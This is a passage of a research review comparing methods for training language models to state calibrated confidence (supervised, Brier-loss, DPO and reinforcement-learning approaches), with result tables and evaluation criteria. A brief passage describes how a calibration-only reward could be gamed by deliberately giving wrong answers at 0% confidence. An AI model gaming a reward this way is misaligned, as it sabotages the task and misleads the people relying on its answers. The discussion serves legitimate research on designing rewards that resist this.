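A preference pair records only which confidence statement was preferred, so with a small β, DPO pushes the model towards the statement preferred more often rather than towards the true probability. Other methods train on the probability itself, using either supervised training with success rates or a Brier loss, or reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. If these methods work as well, a preference stage may be unnecessary.

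### Supervised training alone

Jang and colleagues' confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT) has a single stage. The label is the fraction of ten sampled answers that are correct, and the loss covers only the stated confidence. The table gives results on the GSM8K maths problems for both models they trained.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 68.7% | 0.207 | 0.255 | 0.51 |
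| Llama 3.2 3B | CSFT | 71.3% | 0.057 | 0.145 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 67.9% | 0.193 | 0.292 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | CSFT | 69.6% | 0.055 | 0.229 | 0.68 |

The two trained models have almost the same ECE, but Llama's stated confidence is more useful than Qwen's. Llama's Brier score is 0.145, which is better than the score of about 0.204 it would get by stating 71.3% every time. Qwen's is 0.229, which is worse than the score of about 0.211 it would get by stating 69.6% every time.

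The small gain in accuracy seems to depend on the labels. When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on random confidence labels, accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with the correct ones and responses were about 49 tokens shorter, both close to the untrained model's figures. About 20% of the trained model's responses included some self-checking, such as a recalculation, compared with under 1.5% before training. Learning which questions are hard may therefore lead the model to check its work. But with 1,319 test questions, a two-point difference in accuracy could be chance.

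The order of answer and confidence matters too. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, accuracy fell below the untrained model's.

#### A Brier loss over confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, need only one graded answer per question. After the model has answered, they read the probability q_i that it gives to each possible confidence level i, from 0 to N. The loss is the average squared error over those levels:

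$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose 70% of answers of a certain kind are correct. The expected squared error is then 0.30 for stating 100%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.21 for stating 70%. Because the loss is a weighted average of these errors, it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level with the smallest error, which is the level closest to 70%.

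Cross-entropy on correct-or-incorrect labels and DPO on pairs made from single graded answers both push the model towards stating extreme confidence. The Brier loss avoids this because it depends on how far each stated confidence is from the result.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They also retrained the same models with LACIE, the listener-based DPO method. The table gives ECE, AUROC and accuracy, in that order, on new HotpotQA questions.

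| Model | Before training | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480, 0.69, 36.2% | 0.295, 0.72, 18.5% | 0.041, 0.74, 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631, 0.69, 29.0% | 0.552, 0.71, 28.8% | 0.421, 0.72, 28.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677, 0.52, 31.6% | 0.563, 0.65, 24.9% | 0.103, 0.79, 30.4% |

ConfTuner had the best calibration and discrimination for every model. But Qwen's ECE was still 0.421, so a sound loss doesn't guarantee a good result, and Li and colleagues give no specific reason for Qwen's smaller improvement. Averaged over their five tests, ConfTuner also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Llama and by 0.6 points each for Qwen and Ministral. LACIE lowered it by 11.8 points for Llama, 0.6 for Qwen and 5.4 for Ministral.

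This is the closest these studies come to comparing a Brier loss with preference training, but it gives little evidence about SFT followed by DPO. LACIE has no SFT stage of its own, and it trains a model to sound appropriately confident to a listener, whereas in this test the model had to state a percentage.

For Llama, Li and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss to the Brier loss, which scores confidence levels but doesn't train the model to state one. Without the SFT loss, the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself, and ECE was 0.072 instead of 0.041.

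Much of the information ConfTuner uses seems to be available without retraining the whole model. Li and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on Llama's final internal state, starting from the weights of the model's output layer. On HotpotQA, this layer had an ECE of 0.058 and an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.041 and 0.738 for ConfTuner.

### A reward for calibration

Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score as a reward. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model states a confidence c, the expected reward is:

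$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-(c-y)^2\bigr] &= -p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2\\ &= -(c-p)^2-p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

As noted earlier, the best stated confidence is therefore c = p.

The last term, −p(1 − p), causes a problem when the same reward also trains the answers. It is zero whether an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

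Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its expected reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y-(c-y)^2\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The best confidence is still c = p, which gives a reward of p². This reward rises with the chance of being correct, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability.

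A logarithmic score would not work as well here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. Its penalties have no upper limit, so one point for a correct answer can't always outweigh them. With natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5 7B model with GRPO, using the RLCR reward for one version and a reward for correctness alone for another. For a third version, they trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The table gives accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in that order. The first column covers HotpotQA with supporting paragraphs, and the second is an average over three sets of maths problems. For each column, they trained on the same kind of question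 as they tested.

| Training | HotpotQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.53, 0.54 | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.40, 0.56 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.37, 0.50 | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.28, 0.47 |
| Correctness reward + second model | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.22, 0.66 | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.15, 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.21, 0.69 | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.17, 0.67 |
| SFT, then RLCR | – | 72.2%, 0.08, 0.14, 0.78 |

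RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, which is what a model would score if it always stated 100% confidence.

The reward affects calibration more than the prompt does. RLCR models also write an analysis of their doubts before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and it wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

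The RLCR paper also tests a short SFT stage before RLCR for maths, using 500 of the base model's solutions, each followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis of possible errors. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. But on five sets of questions outside maths, average accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the untrained model. The paper suggests that SFT may have made the model forget other abilities. An SFT stage can therefore make answers less accurate even when reinforcement learning follows it.

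*Rewarding Doubt* (2025, later at ICLR 2026) uses a logarithmic reward with a capped penalty. Damani and colleagues point out that the reward covers only calibration, so a model might learn to give wrong answers with no confidence. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this risk when they use the method, because they first train the model for correctness and then train only its confidence, no longer its reasoning.

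### Where reinforcement learning runs into trouble

#### Overconfidence after training for correctness

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to state lower confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared training with this kind of reward to SFT on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a request is safe. The study measured the token probability of the chosen label rather than stated confidence. The averages below, calculated from its published results, cover all three models and four tests.

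| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO for correctness | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO + calibration loss on the label | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO lowered ECE compared with the untrained model, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this mostly to higher accuracy, because nearly all the confidences stayed close to 100%. The GRPO models also wrote out their reasoning before the label, while the SFT models gave the label at once, which may explain much of the difference between them in both accuracy and ECE.

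Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label, the model switched to the new label in at least 92% of cases, usually still with a probability near 1. The label's probability therefore mostly reflects what the reasoning concluded, as it probably did in Parikh and colleagues' experiments. A confidence stated after the answer can avoid this weakness, because training can teach the model to judge the reasoning.

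#### Accuracy and calibration in one reward

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model's high-confidence responses are correct more often than its low-confidence ones, producing fewer high-confidence responses lowers its average confidence but also its accuracy.

This is consistent with the RLCR proof, because the proof concerns the best possible outcome and the conflict concerns the steps towards it. The conflict also depends on treating each response and its confidence as a unit. A model that keeps its answer and changes only the stated confidence can improve its calibration without losing correct answers.

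Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), uses this by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target that combines the success rate of the group of sampled responses with the correctness of the individual response.

They trained Qwen3 8B and tested it on five sets of maths competition problems. The table gives averages.

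| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO for correctness | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separating the rewards raised accuracy by 3.5 points and halved ECE, which is the best evidence here that the two objectives interfere. RLCR provides weaker evidence because its accuracy is only 0.9 points below the GRPO model's in the fairer comparison, where both models state a confidence. The GRPO model got 57.4% right in that setting, compared with 60.4% when Ma and colleagues measured its token probabilities instead.

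RLCR trailed GRPO only on the two hardest tests, by 7.2 and 4.2 points on two years of AIME, an American maths competition. It led by 1.6 to 3.0 points on the other three tests. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 7.2 points is about two problems.

If the loss is real, the form of the reward may contribute to it. At a given confidence c, RLCR's reward is 2c higher for a correct response than for an incorrect one. At 10% confidence, the difference is only 0.2 points, compared with 1 point under a plain correctness reward, so RLCR rewards solving a problem less when the model's confidence is low. Dividing rewards by their spread within each group, as standard GRPO does, would offset part of this. Neither study tested this explanation.

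DCPO has a theoretical weakness because its confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a question has a 70% success rate and the target gives equal weight to the group's success rate and the response's own correctness, correct responses get a target of 85% and incorrect ones 35%. A model that can't tell them apart does best by stating 85%, the more common target, although 70% would be calibrated. In practice, the combined target still led to a lower ECE than the group's success rate alone (0.209) or individual correctness alone (0.138).

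#### Confidence values that stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence statements that the model makes. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model kept using a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They show that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks with its probability. If the model states value i with probability π_i, the gradient on that value's score z_i (its input to the softmax) is:

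$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

u_i is the expected reward for stating value i, and J is its average over all values. Suppose a model can state only 95% or 30%, and its answers of a certain kind have a 30% chance of being right. The table shows how strongly three losses push up the score for "30%", depending on how often the model already states it. The figures are calculated from the formulas, with "30%" as the SFT target and the preferred response in a DPO pair against "95%".

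| Probability of "30%" | SFT | DPO, β = 0.1, first step | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.106 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The columns have different scales, so the useful comparison is within each column. As "30%" becomes rarer, the push from SFT grows, the push from DPO stays the same, and the push from the Brier reward almost disappears. In practice, GRPO also has to sample the value. If "30%" has a probability of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses won't contain it.

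This gives DPO one advantage over reinforcement learning, provided someone writes the confidence values into the pairs instead of sampling them from the model. ConfTuner has the same gradient as the Brier reward. It uses every confidence level at each step, so it doesn't depend on which levels happen to be sampled, but its effect on the probability of a rare level is just as weak. This weak effect might explain why Qwen improved so little, though Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

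### What supervised training has to do before a second stage

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage that makes the whole range of confidence values common before reinforcement learning starts. They use the averaged targets described earlier, with success rates from 50 responses to each question. Of these targets, 61% are exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solves many questions every time or never, so they select equal numbers of responses for each target value.

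The loss leaves out incorrect solutions. It averages the confidence tokens separately from the reasoning and answer tokens and weights the two averages equally, so the thousands of reasoning tokens don't outweigh the few confidence tokens.

Selecting equal numbers of responses for each target changes how often each target occurs, which could make the model underconfident. Suppose the model can't distinguish 900 responses with a target of 100% from 100 with a target of 50%. The average target is 95%, but balancing lowers it to 75%. However, Wang and colleagues report that calibration was comparable with and without balancing.

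Using CalibSFT before each of five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, reportedly lowered calibration error and improved discrimination at similar accuracy on 16 sets of maths and general reasoning questions. It was not tested before DPO, but it should help there too, because a confidence value that SFT leaves very rare can also stay rare after DPO.

However, a bias from balancing may be harder to remove with DPO than with reinforcement learning. A Brier reward pushes the model towards the true probability from any starting point, whereas DPO with a large β keeps much of the reference model's bias.

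### What each method needs

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they work.

| Method | Graded answers | New samples during training | Control over the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSFT | Ten per question | None | A loss on the confidence tokens alone |
| ConfTuner | One per question | None | The model's probability for every level on a fixed scale |
| SFT, then DPO | Enough to set the targets and choose the winners | None | Two responses with different confidence statements, as numbers or words |
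| RLCR | Every sampled response | 32 per question | A number that a program can read |
| DCPO | Every sampled response | 8 per question | A marker between the answer and the number |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 50 per question, then every new sample | As many as the second stage needs | Separate losses for the answer and the confidence |

ConfTuner needs by far the fewest training resources of the methods with published figures. Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 answers in four minutes on four GPUs, while LACIE needed 100,000 sampled responses and 26 minutes. On HotpotQA, RLCR used 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, or about 640,000 graded responses. Grading that many is practical when a program can check the answers, but expensive when a person or a large model has to.

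DPO needs no new samples during training, although it does need preference pairs built beforehand. It also works with sentences such as "I am not sure when she was born", which ConfTuner's fixed scale cannot represent. RLCR and DCPO would need to convert such a sentence into a number before they could reward it.

None of these studies compares its method with SFT followed by DPO on confidence pairs, so it is unknown whether DPO would improve on CSFT or ConfTuner, or come close to RLCR or DCPO. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Liu and Wang, who compared DPO with GRPO and reached different conclusions. A fair test would train three copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same graded answers, one with DPO, one with a Brier loss and one with a Brier reward.

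## Does the trained confidence hold up on new questions and other ways of asking?

Most of the results so far come from testing the model on questions much like those in training and asking for its confidence in the same way. Under those conditions, a model can look well calibrated without judging its individual answers, because a simpler rule may fit the training questions just as well. Three tests can detect such rules.

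| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | The topic of the questions | The request for a confidence |
| New request | The prompt, scale or task through which the model expresses confidence | The kind of question |
| New wording | How an answer is written | The question and the meaning of the answer |

### What a model could learn instead

A model can appear well calibrated by stating its average success rate for each type of question. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions, getting 90 right, and 100 hard ones, getting 30 right. If it states 90% for every easy question and 30% for every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81. Yet its AUROC within each type is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Lin and colleagues' training labels had one number per type of problem, so a model could match them by following this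 rule. Calculating AUROC separately for each type reveals the problem. Testing on new subject matter can reveal it too, because the model has no learned average for an unfamiliar type.

The model may also have learned only to hedge, such as by stating 60% every time. Testing it on easier or harder questions reveals this, because its accuracy changes while its stated confidence does not. If the model has learned to hedge only in response to one prompt, a differently worded prompt may bring back the old overconfidence.

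A model could also base its confidence on how familiar an answer looks. Common names and spellings are often correct, so this works reasonably well on ordinary questions. Only the wording test separates familiarity from correctness, because it changes how the answer looks but not whether it is right.

### Unseen topics and short questions

Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on WildHallu, a set of subjects that people had asked chatbots about. They then tested the models on Bios, which covers people of widely varying fame, and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The table gives the Brier score, ECE and rank correlation, in that order, for fixed passages.

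| Model and test | Before training | More SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Bios | 0.209, 0.241, 0.01 | 0.166, 0.258, 0.56 | 0.090, 0.073, 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 0.217, 0.237, 0.05 | 0.180, 0.259, 0.53 | 0.096, 0.017, 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bios | 0.245, 0.288, 0.36 | 0.188, 0.251, 0.55 | 0.075, 0.073, 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | 0.240, 0.277, 0.24 | 0.258, 0.326, 0.37 | 0.116, 0.132, 0.65 |

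Models trained with DPO remained better calibrated than those trained with SFT alone, on both datasets and for both models. SFT alone transferred badly, and on PopQA it left Gemma with a higher ECE than before training. DPO also had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. But DPO's calibration transferred less well to PopQA for Gemma, whose ECE was 0.013 on WildHallu and ten times that on PopQA.

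The new topics are a fairly mild test, because the models still wrote or scored a paragraph about a named subject, with the same scale, and GPT-4o still graded the sentences. Fame could also explain part of the rank correlation on Bios, because models make more mistakes about obscure people. A model would get a good correlation if it gave high scores to every sentence about a famous person and low scores to every sentence about an obscure one. Calculating the correlation within each passage would rule this out, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

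The published examples show that the DPO model has some ability to assign lower confidence to false sentences within a passage. In a passage about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, it gave 2 out of 10 to the false claim that doctors treat the disease with antibiotics, and 7 to 9 to most of the other sentences. But in a passage about a US Supreme Court ruling on scientific evidence, it gave 8 to the false claim that the ruling made a panel of court-appointed advisers responsible for evaluating such evidence.

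Short trivia questions are a bigger change, because the answer is a few words instead of a paragraph. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| P(True) | 0.211 | 0.601 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.122 | 0.734 |
| More SFT | 0.020 | 0.563 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.069 | 0.712 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.063 | 0.692 |

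SFT alone had the lowest ECE but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The DPO model separated them almost as well as measuring agreement among repeated answers, which requires sampling many answers to each question. *Rewarding Doubt*, trained on TriviaQA itself with about 30 times as many examples, reached an AUROC of 0.859, so training on the target kind of question seems to help a lot.

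### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, varied both the subject matter and the task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B with supervised training alone, so their results show how far trained confidence carries over to new subjects and tasks, but not whether adding a DPO stage would help.

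The training covered two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states a confidence between 0 and 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both.

The training targets for both tasks came from ten sampled answers per question. A question's consistency is the share of those answers that match the most common one. For ratings, the researchers replaced this share with the accuracy they had measured at that level of consistency. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They then added random noise of up to five percentage points to keep the model from memorising a few values. For comparisons, the target was the question with the higher consistency. These targets differ between questions of the same type.

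Training on the rating task worked well for new questions from the same datasets. On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting ECE was high partly because the researchers had removed many questions that the model answered the same way every time, which left a harder set. A general drop in confidence could explain much of the fall in ECE, but not the rise in AUROC. Accuracy stayed about the same.

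The harder test used three datasets the model was not trained on: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together. The rating rows give AUROC and ECE. The comparison rows cover pairs in which the model got exactly one question right, and show how often it picked that question.

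| Task and test | Before training | Trained on rating | Trained on comparison | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| Rating, MetaMedQA | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| Rating, LegalBench | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |
| Comparison, TruthfulQA | 47% | 44% | 56% | 58% |
| Comparison, MetaMedQA | 66% | 74% | 80% | 78% |
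| Comparison, LegalBench | 70% | 74% | 66% | 73% |

Training on ratings improved discrimination (AUROC) on all three new subjects, although the gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. Calibration improved on two of them but worsened on TruthfulQA, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The researchers do not mark this rise as significant. The hard training questions may have taught the model to state low confidence in general, which would not suit a test with only two options per question.

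Training on a variety of subjects seems to matter. When the model was trained in the comparison skill on only one of the three datasets, it improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that neither skill carries over to the other and that the model learns them as separate routines. Training on comparisons did not improve the AUROC of the ratings, which supports this, but training on ratings significantly raised the share of correct picks on MetaMedQA, from 66% to 74%. The conclusion fits better with their other measure, which counts a pick as right if the chosen question has the higher consistency. Training on ratings brought no gain on that measure in any of the three subjects.

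Training on both ratings and comparisons gave the best AUROC for ratings on all three new subjects, with an average of 0.76, compared with 0.73 after training on ratings alone. For Llama, adding comparisons raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74. But joint training did not help Llama compare questions. Its consistency score was 0.66, against 0.69 after training on comparisons alone. Joint training probably also used more examples, which may explain some of the gains.

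Smaller changes to the request also matter. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores in a passage, both the Brier score and discrimination got worse. The rank correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.52 for the DPO version of Llama and from 0.57 to 0.43 for the GRPO version.

### The same answer in other words

Two studies from 2026 measured stated confidence with tests that models trained for confidence through SFT and then DPO should pass. Neither study included such models, so the results do not show that these models fail the tests.

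In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) put questions from four datasets to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including an answer, and let the model add only the probability that the answer was correct. They did not tell the model who had written the answer. As a check, they also supplied the model's own answer, which changed its average confidence by at most 2.2 percentage points.

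TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each correct answer. Kim and Kang supplied either the dataset's main form or the first alternative on its list. Over all questions, stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the main form, although both were correct. This gap ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B. The gap was 0.152 on questions where the two forms differed and almost zero where they were identical.

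Familiarity with the main form is a plausible explanation. When a model answered correctly on its own, it used the main form 77% of the time and the first alternative 18% of the time. A less common form may also make a model less certain that the answer refers to the right person or thing, which would be a more reasonable cause for doubt. In either case, stated confidence that changes by 15 points with the spelling is risky to use for checking answers from another source.

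Kim and Kang also compared correct answers with wrong answers that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average, and in 22% of pairs it received less. On TriviaQA, the correct answer received 0.074 more confidence than the wrong one when written in its main form, but 0.019 less when written in its first alternative form.

The comparison is a hard test because it uses only questions that another model had got wrong. The tested models' own accuracy on these questions was just 24%, so much of the weak separation may come from their being unable to answer them. When the supplied answer belonged to an entirely different question, average confidence fell to 0.183, so confidence did depend on the answer's content.

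#### Token probabilities also depend on the prompt

Many studies judge stated confidence by comparing it with token probabilities, which also change with the prompt. Kim and Kang calculated each answer's token probability twice, once after the question alone and once after the prompt that had asked for the answer and a confidence. The average rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than token probability with the first prompt and worse with the second.

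A claim that training has made stated confidence better than token probability means little without the full prompt used to obtain each. Results from methods such as *Direct Confidence Alignment*, which use token probabilities as training targets, also mean little without the full prompts.

### Correctness or readiness to commit?

Stated confidence might also reflect whether a model will stand by an answer, rather than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separated the two with a two-phase experiment. The model first answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence. It had not yet been told that a decision would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

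Kumaran measured how well stated confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence scale, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token-probability confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

The difference of 0.16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfectly calibrated model could produce a similar one. If such a model's stated confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it commits whenever its confidence is above 50%, then confidence predicts the decision to commit with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, a difference of 0.17, because even answers given at 80% confidence are wrong one time in five.

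Kumaran recognises this problem and adds a stricter test. He removes the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict, then checks whether the remainder predicts the decision and correctness. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than chance. The main conclusion also held after he controlled for each question's difficulty.

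Stated confidence in these models therefore partly reflects something that affects behaviour but has little to do with whether the answer is right. This could be a separate willingness to commit to an answer, or it could be mistaken belief, since a model that wrongly believes an answer would also state high confidence and stand by it. This experiment can't easily distinguish the two.

The result matters for confidence training because a model could learn another shortcut, stating high confidence whenever it would commit to an answer. This could fit the training targets fairly well, since the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. One could check for the shortcut by calculating AUROC for correctness on only the answers to which the trained model commits. If it is near 0.5, the stated confidence gives the user no information about correctness beyond the decision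 to answer.

### What a convincing evaluation would contain

An evaluation of SFT followed by DPO should apply the same tests to the original model, the SFT checkpoint and the final model, and report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. It would need the following:

- **Held-out domains.** At least one should be much easier than the training data and one much harder, to reveal a habit of hedging. The format should change as well as the topic, as in Zhang and colleagues' test on short questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA and with human listeners are also useful models.
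- **Several elicitation prompts.** These should include a different scale, a request to rate a supplied answer and a comparison between two questions. For supplied answers, the test should include more than one accepted wording and some plausible wrong answers.
- **A baseline that knows only the question type.** It states the model's average accuracy on each type, measured on separate questions. In the example with easy and hard questions, this baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.81, so a trained model with the same score has shown no ability to judge individual answers.
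- **A fixed rule for grading.** When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting answers that contained the right text, measured accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on three of their datasets. A change like that can alter ECE as much as training does.
- **Intervals over training seeds.** Steyvers and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling the test questions, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions but not how much it would vary if they trained the model again. For a two-stage method, each repeat should start with SFT, because a different SFT checkpoint also gives DPO a different reference model.
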